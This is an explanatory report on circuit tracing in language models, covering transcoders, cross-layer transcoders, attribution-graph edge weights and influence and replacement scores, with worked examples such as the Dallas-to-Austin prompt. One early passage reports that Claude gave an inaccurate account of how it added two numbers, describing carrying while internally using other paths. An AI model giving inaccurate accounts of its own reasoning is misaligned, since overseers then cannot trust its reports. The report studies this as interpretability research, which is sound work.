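# Circuit tracing with attribution graphs: how language models complete facts, antonyms, analogies and categories

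## What circuit tracing tries to explain

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model predicted a particular next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into steps a person can follow. A researcher takes one short prompt and one predicted word, rewrites the model's computation on that prompt in terms of units with readable meanings, and traces the prediction back through those units to the words of the prompt. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

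The usual introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continues it with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may do something similar, or it may have memorized the ending of a near-identical sentence from its training data and produce "Austin" without using Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both a route through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it.

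The output alone could not have settled this, because a model that had only memorised the sentence would print the same word. The model's own account of its method can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, reports that Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Internally, it had used one path to approximate the sum while another worked out the last digit.

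These steps all happen before the model writes anything. They are separate from the "chain of thought" that many current models write out before answering.

### How a model produces one token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In one run, called a forward pass, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. It therefore produces "Austin" in a single forward pass, and any use it makes of Texas has to happen within that pass.

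The pass begins by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention and then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Leaving aside a rescaling step known as normalisation, the whole architecture comes down to two lines repeated many times:

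x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. Every part of the model only adds to the stream, so that final vector is the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs. A researcher can therefore ask how much each term raised or lowered the logit for "Austin". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever an early layer writes stays available until a later layer deletes it, so two layers far apart can interact directly.

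The MLP layer works within one token position. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. The model needs it to complete the Dallas prompt because it makes its prediction at the last token, "is", whose embedding contains nothing about Dallas. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key (QK) part compares the current position with itself and every earlier one to produce the attention pattern, a set of weights for how much the head takes from each position. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from those positions.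 If x_i is the vector at position i, the head adds the sum over j of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j to position i, where the weights A_ij come from a softmax over the products x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.

For a fixed attention pattern, the OV part is linear, so doubling the length of the vector at "Dallas" doubles what the head delivers to "is". The QK part is not linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the best-known form of the method, takes the attention pattern as given and traces only what flows through it. Its graphs can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the head attended to "Dallas". For some prompts, this leaves out the interesting part of the computation.

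### Why researchers looked for units other than neurons

Neurons make poor units for a trace, although the model is built out of them, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and an arrow from such a neuron to "Austin" would explain very little.

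The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call such a concept a feature and usually picture it as a direction in the space of activations, so a vector inside the model is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, because each active feature looks a little like several others being weakly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference is rare and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses.

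Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

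Theorists are still working on superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes it as a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Because there are more features than neurons, some neurons must serve more than one feature.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the geometry. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the third and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. Circuit tracing uses the word more practically, for a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs of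 raw neurons can still give useful insights, and more recent work makes a stronger case for using neurons.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders to recover features from superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, wider network that takes in a vector from inside the language model and learns to rebuild it from a small number of active features. These features list the concepts present at that point in the model. A transcoder has nearly the same design, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it decomposes the layer's computation rather than a single representation.

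The second is more useful for tracing. Suppose an autoencoder finds one feature before an MLP layer and another after it, and we want to know whether the earlier one causes the later one. The path between them runs through many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this feature drives some later feature, but it cannot show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature fires on other inputs without activating it.

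A transcoder replaces the tangle with something much simpler. For an MLP input x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and z lists how active each feature is. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what switches it on, and a decoder vector, which is what it writes when it is on. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term rewards accurate imitation, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

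The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token position is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, since the dot product is fixed after training. If an attention head lies between the two features, the product also includes the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a feature of interest, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat the process backward from each of those.

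Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the researchers inspected 50 random features of each kind. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable, and could make no sense of one transcoder feature and four autoencoder features. The samples are too small for the difference to mean much. A more serious concern is that a transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs but compute them by different steps, so anything found in it remains a hypothesis about the original model until an experiment on that model confirms it.

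### Where the method came from

The word "circuit" comes from research on image classifiers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Chris Olah and co-workers proposed in 2020 to treat a network as a graph, with features as nodes and weights as edges, and to look for the sub-graphs responsible for particular behaviours. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) applied this approach to language models, but only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Its best-known finding was the induction circuit, in which a pair of attention heads finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The paper reports "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far" and calls this a major weakness.

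Transcoders filled that gap. Others had suggested them without pursuing the idea, and in 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues used them to build circuits for GPT-2 small and other models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that took the approach much further. Ameisen and colleagues described the method and tried it on an 18-layer research model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially that of the 2024 paper. Their additions include features that write to all later layers instead of one, explicit nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and an interactive viewer.

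Outsiders could not run any of this on Claude because its weights are private. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 29 May 2025) announced a library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski that draws attribution graphs for open models, at first Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The research group Decode hosts a version on its website Neuronpedia that needs no programming. Researchers at five organisations wrote in a joint post, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that by August 2025 users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and that several groups had independently rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Neuronpedia has since added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention.

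### The test prompts

Ameisen and colleagues developed their technique partly on short prompts chosen to exercise basic abilities such as factual recall and analogy. Five of these prompts are most relevant to this report.

| Prompt | Next token | A plausible middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of | basketball | Jordan is a basketball figure, and the answer has to be a sport |
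| The opposite of "small" is " | big | The quality in question is size, and it has to be reversed |
| Mexico:peso :: Europe: | euro | Each pair links a place to its currency |
| Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen: | Denmark | Each pair links a capital to its country |
| grass: green sky: blue corn: yellow carrot: orange strawberry: | red | The list pairs things with their colours |

The right-hand column lists guesses a person might make before looking inside the model. They are useful because experiments can show them to be wrong. If a model represents "currency" before producing "euro", the graph should contain features for "currency", and suppressing those features should make "euro" less likely. These prompts also have clear correct answers, so it is easy to choose the token whose logit the graph is traced back from.

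Prompt length also matters, because even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges before pruning. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from these successes.

A drawback of prompts this simple is that they draw on common knowledge, which a model is most likely to have memorised. Copenhagen and Denmark appear together so often in ordinary text that a model could complete the capital analogy correctly without using the Zagreb pair.

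## Replacing the model's MLP layers with readable features

To draw a graph for the Dallas prompt or the currency analogy, a researcher first needs a version of the model with readable features in place of its MLP layers. Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can also write to every later layer.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to avoid repeated features in the graph. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and the normalisation step divides by its length, so old information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. PLTs need a new feature each time the information is amplified, which fills the graph with near-copies, while a CLT can represent all the amplification steps with one feature.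 On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the answer was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT.

### The equations

A CLT has one set of features for each MLP layer. Take a single token position, and let x^ℓ be the residual stream vector there at layer ℓ. The encoder computes how active each of that layer's features is:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

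Each row of W_enc^ℓ is one feature's encoder vector. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, so most entries of a^ℓ are zero.

The CLT then estimates the output of MLP layer ℓ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of the true output y^ℓ. The matrix W_dec^(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors that layer k's features use to write to layer ℓ. A feature in layer 3 therefore reads the residual stream only at layer 3, but has separate decoder vectors for layer 3 and each later layer. For a PLT, the sum has only its last term.

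Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The reconstruction loss, L_MSE, is the same squared error as for a single transcoder, summed over layers. In the sparsity loss, i runs over the features of layer ℓ, a_i^ℓ is the activation of feature i, and ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of that feature's decoder vectors. If the loss left out this length, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

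The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty on a strongly active feature is about λ no matter how active it is, whereas an L1 penalty keeps growing with activation. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant c sets how quickly the curve levels off, and λ again balances sparsity against accuracy.

### How closely the features imitate the model

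Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest of each:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

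In both cases fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. The researchers aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token at most, because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs. Measured by their error, the features behind the published findings on Haiku miss more than a fifth of its MLP layers' output.

These errors were measured by testing each layer on clean inputs from the original model. A harder test is to run the replacement model, which swaps every MLP output for its reconstruction at once and computes attention as usual. Its later layers receive inputs that earlier reconstructions have distorted, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs, so errors can compound.

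With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts, and PLTs did worse. The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. The researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. For example, one prompt ends with "stay and work in her lab over the", and the next word is "summer".

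This filter removes the easiest tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7 per cent, for a replacement model of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. That figure comes from the paper's own task prompts, so the two results cannot be ranked against each other.

### The local replacement model

A replacement model that often predicts a different word cannot explain why the original predicted "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model, in three steps:

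1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers its normalisation steps divide by.
2. Hold the attention patterns and those divisors fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, work out the reconstruction error, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, and add it back as a constant.

With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, each feature's threshold is the only non-linear step left. The input to any feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and these contributions become the edges of the attribution graph.

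Each error vector becomes an error node in the graph. It can raise or lower the activation of later features, but nothing leads into it, because the CLT doesn't show how the missing part arose. A trace therefore stops when it reaches an error node, which sometimes ruins the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

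Adding the errors back makes every activation and logit match the original model exactly on that prompt. This match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because the error nodes "absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture" (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Even a transcoder whose features never activated would produce an exact match, since the error nodes would supply the missing output.

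Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. To see how quickly it diverges, they made the same small change inside it and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers. PLTs gave broadly similar results on this measure.

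### How a good imitation can use different steps

Even a transcoder with no errors could still work by different steps from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same method. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear about 5 per cent of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated for this whole input and produced its output. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training favoured this shortcut, although the original network treated the input like any other.

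The result makes it harder to tell whether a model has memorised "Austin", because a feature that seems to hold a memorised sentence may reflect what the transcoder memorised during its own training.

Olah also suggests comparing the two systems' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value network, changing the first input affects only the first output. The memorised feature breaks this pattern by linking the first three inputs and outputs. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, the feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

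Real transcoders do poorly on this comparison. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder on Google's Gemma 3 4B, where 1 is a perfect match. Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian, so a perfect score is probably the wrong target, but 0.3 is still low.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In a pair with about 32,000 features each, about 9,800 features had a close counterpart in the other transcoder. With a million features each, only about 22,000 did. Most features in a large transcoder therefore depend on the random starting values, and the ones that recur mostly correspond to single neurons, which a later section discusses.

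A further problem, specific to CLTs, is that they can reproduce a network's outputs without following its intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features activated. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A PLT can't do this because its second-layer features have to read the intermediate results, as the real network does.

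The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Giving an active feature more decoder vectors adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. Writing with equal strength to four layers instead of one only doubles that length, whereas using four separate features would roughly quadruple the penalty.

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while comparably trained PLTs had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in PLT graphs it built up steadily with depth.

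PLTs and CLTs can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The PLT graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. Suppressing them had the same effect on a licence the researchers had invented, so the features were not specific to the memorised text. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested plain memorisation.

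This evidence is weaker than that from the toy example because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the PLT could be showing structure that the model doesn't have. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that CLTs can hide steps, after one hid a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that PLTs showed. In multi-step reasoning, a missing middle step in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skips it.

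### Cross-layer, per-layer and skip transcoders

The broadest comparison of designs is in the August 2025 joint post that opens with the essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Shabalin, Piotrowski and three colleagues trained several designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared the designs mainly by replacement score, the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that travels through features without passing through an error node.

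| Type | What it uses to estimate an MLP layer's output | Replacement score on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer (PLT) | Features of that layer | The baseline |
| Cross-layer (CLT) | Features of that layer and all earlier ones | Generally higher, even with equal numbers of parameters |
| Skip PLT | Features of that layer, plus a linear function of its input | Usually no higher, and often lower |
| Incremental CLT | Features with an encoder and decoder in every layer, whose activity accumulates | Similar to a PLT of equal size; with a skip connection, similar to a CLT |

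CLTs were consistently but not dramatically better than PLTs, though the gap can be large on a single prompt. For "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs.

Paulo and colleagues proposed skip transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). These add a linear function to handle the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour, which leaves less for the features to explain. The addition lowered reconstruction error but, disappointingly, did not raise the replacement score. The researchers think the linear part carries forward errors from earlier layers along with the useful signal. Reconstruction error takes all of the linear part's output into account, but the replacement score counts only what comes from features.

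Another experiment showed even more clearly that one measure can improve while the other gets worse. The group trained a skip PLT for GPT-2 further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The gap between the two sets of predictions, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Reconstruction error hardly changed, and the graphs became slightly worse, with the replacement score dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

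Reconstruction error still correlates fairly well with the replacement score within a given design, and it is much easier to optimise. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried training on the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

### What training costs

A PLT feature has one decoder vector. A CLT feature in the first of 20 layers has 20, and the average over all layers is about ten, so CLTs need far more memory. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, in hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip:

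| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

They argue that a CLT is worth the compute it takes to train. It needs fewer features than a set of PLTs to reach the same quality, and with equal training compute it did as well or better on their measures. It also has to be trained only once per model, since every later graph reuses the same features.

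Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for every token, and the joint post puts this data at more than 130 terabytes for Llama 1B on a billion tokens.

CLT-Forge, an open-source library that Draye and colleagues released in 2026, makes the process manageable for a university group. It stores the recorded activations as compressed 8-bit numbers, which cut one training set from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The 8-bit format introduces a 12.5 per cent error in the stored values. The library also divides the features among several chips, so no single chip has to hold them all. Once few enough features are active, it looks up only their decoder vectors.

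With these changes the team trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The CLT had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in all, and was trained on 300 million tokens. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of around 0.8 for their CLTs. Anyone who does not want to train their own can download finished transcoders, including the set for Gemma 3 described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025).

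### Newer designs

TopK, a common alternative to JumpReLU, limits a CLT's active features by keeping only the K most active in each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead selects the most active features across all layers together, so a layer that does more work on a given token can use more features. At 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 over the layer-by-layer version, averaged across 100 prompts. The gain is modest, and a higher replacement score does not show that the features follow the model's own steps.

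Lange and colleagues propose two changes to address that problem. One is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The other is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. A shortcut could then skip only a few layers at a time, and training would take less compute. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers needs about 400 decoder matrices, compared with more than 3,000 for a full CLT.

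*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a different approach, which limits the connections between features. Training determines which pairs of features can interact, and these pairs stay the same for every prompt. Allowing fewer connections makes the reconstruction less accurate, but the result is closer to a fixed wiring diagram than to a trace of one prompt.

All of these designs still copy their attention patterns from the original model. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University has replaced the attention layers too. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) split attention into thousands of small heads. Only a few of these heads are active at once, and each writes along a single direction. The group combines them with transcoders to build what it calls a Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia's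 *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, with attention units as a separate type of node.

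## Computing, pruning and scoring the graph

An attribution graph draws the contributions to each feature in the local replacement model as weighted arrows. Ameisen and colleagues use four types of node:

| Node | There is one for each | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | token of the prompt, represented by its embedding | no | yes |
| Feature | active feature at each position where it is active | yes | yes |
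| Error | MLP layer at each token position | no | yes |
| Logit | candidate next token | yes | no |

A feature active at two positions gets two nodes, so a "Texas" feature might have one node at the word "Dallas" and another at "is". The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model averages 88 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt gives about 880 feature nodes. It also gives 10 token nodes and 170 error nodes, one per token for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP.

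A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but nearly all are very unlikely to come next, so the graph needs only a few logit nodes. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer already account for 95 per cent of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, for example "Austin" minus "Houston". This removes features that raise both logits equally and leaves those that favour one city over the other.

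### The weight of an edge

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

E(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of it. The pre-activation is the feature's value before its threshold applies. For a cross-layer transcoder,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Here d_s^ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J^ℓ describes how the frozen model maps a vector at the source's position in layer ℓ to a vector at the target's position and layer. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's, so one edge combines everything the source writes to those layers. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has a single term.

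J^ℓ is a sum over routes. At each layer, a vector can stay at its position in the residual stream unchanged, or an attention head can move it to a later position, multiplying it by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Each route contributes the product of its steps. No route passes through an MLP layer, so an effect that passes through one appears in the graph as a longer path through some other feature.

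Token and error nodes have no activation or decoder, so their own vectors replace a_s · d_s^ℓ. In an invented example, two attention heads carry the embedding of "Dallas" to the position of a "Texas" feature. The first head has an attention weight of 0.5, and the product of the embedding, its OV matrix and the encoder vector is 9. The second has an attention weight of 0.1 and a product of −5. The edge weight is 0.5 × 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.

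Everything that reaches the target this way adds up linearly, so its pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s E(s→t)

If an error node contributes 1 more to the "Texas" feature, the feature's pre-activation is 5. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 5, and the graph accounts for all of it. In the paper by Ameisen and colleagues, the formula for this sum uses w where it should use the whole edge weight, which would leave out the source's activation.

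### One backward pass for each target

Following every route separately would be hopeless, because the number of routes multiplies with each layer. Backpropagation, the procedure that neural networks use in training to work out how each part affects the output, covers them all at once. For each target node, the computation has three steps:

1. Place the target's encoder vector in the residual stream at the target's layer and position. For a logit node, use that token's vector from the unembedding matrix.
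2. Run a backward pass through the original model with "stop-gradients" on the attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant.
3. The pass produces a vector for every earlier layer and position. Take its dot product with what each source writes there, add up the layers, and multiply by the source's activation.

One pass gives all the incoming edges of one target. The stop-gradients on the MLP outputs keep indirect effects out of the direct edges. Without them, the pass would also go through the MLPs' non-linear functions, and the result would only be an approximation.

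Hanna and colleagues contrast transcoder edges with earlier ways of finding feature circuits. One method switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model, which is slow. Gradient-based estimates were faster but less accurate. Transcoder edges are quick to compute and exact, as long as the attention patterns stay frozen.

The number of passes grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. The table of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build only the most important part of the graph. They start at the logits, repeatedly compute the incoming edges of the features that currently seem most influential, and stop at a set number of nodes. They count unexplored nodes as errors.

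Using fewer, coarser nodes also keeps long graphs manageable. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's activations over each turn of a conversation before looking for features. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens then gives about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for single-token features. They use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so their edges are approximate.

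### Adding up the paths

Influence counts every path from a node to the logit, because the direct edge alone is a poor measure of an early node's importance. For example, the token "Dallas" may affect "Austin" mostly by activating "Texas", and the direct edge from "Dallas" to the logit does not include that effect.

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same target. The results form a matrix A, in which A[t, s] is the share of target t's input that comes from source s. Each row sums to 1, except the rows for tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs.

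This invented graph for the Dallas prompt is small enough to work through by hand:

| Target | Edge weights | Shares in A |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | token "Dallas" 4, error node 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| "say a capital" feature | token "capital" 2 | 1.0 |
| "Austin" logit | "Texas" 5, "say a capital" 3, token "Dallas" 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them all:

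B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run from earlier parts of the model to later ones, so no path can go round in a circle and the series stops after a finite number of terms. *Sparse Circuit Anchor Interpretable Neuron*, a method for editing the facts a model has stored that its paper abbreviates to *SCAN* (2026), uses the same construction under the name of total attribution.

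The row of B that belongs to "Austin" gives each node's influence on the answer:

- Token "Dallas": 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6
- "Texas": 0.5
- Token "capital": 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3
- "say a capital": 0.3
- Error node: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backward from "Austin" reaches it. At each step, the walk moves to an input with a probability equal to that input's share. Every walk ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of "Dallas", "capital" and the error node add up to 1. The total for all five nodes is 1.8, because a walk through "Texas" also counts towards the node where it ends.

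If the graph has several logit nodes, the calculation averages their rows of B, weighting each row by its token's probability. The published pseudocode multiplies B and the weights in the opposite order, which averages columns instead of rows. In the example, the "Austin" column contains only zeros because a logit has no outgoing edges, so every node would appear to have no influence.

Stopping the series early gives the influence that arrives within a set number of steps. Ameisen and colleagues use this to calculate average path lengths, such as those for the Copenhagen prompt. In the invented graph, 0.2 of the tokens' influence takes one step and 0.7 takes two, so the average path length is about 1.8 steps.

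### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from tokens rather than from error nodes:

replacement = (influence of tokens) / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes)

The score for the invented graph is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. It measures how much of the answer can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

The completeness score looks at one link at a time. Take each node that has inputs, find the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes, and average these shares, weighted by influence. The weight of a logit node is its probability, for which the example uses 1. "Austin" and "say a capital" receive nothing directly from errors, and "Texas" receives 0.2, so

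completeness = (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.7 / 1.8 ≈ 0.94

Completeness is more lenient than the replacement score. If a path is well explained except for an error at its far end, completeness gives credit for the good links, while the replacement score gives the path no credit.

This difference helps explain why the CLT and PLT graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via" had very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37) but almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78). Errors therefore supply about a fifth of a typical node's input in both graphs. They lower the replacement score more when paths are longer, because each extra link is another chance to end at an error. As a rough check, raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 and 0.78 to the power 3.7, the average path lengths from the Copenhagen prompt, gives 0.60 and 0.40. The path lengths come from a different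 prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the CLT's higher replacement score comes from its shorter paths.

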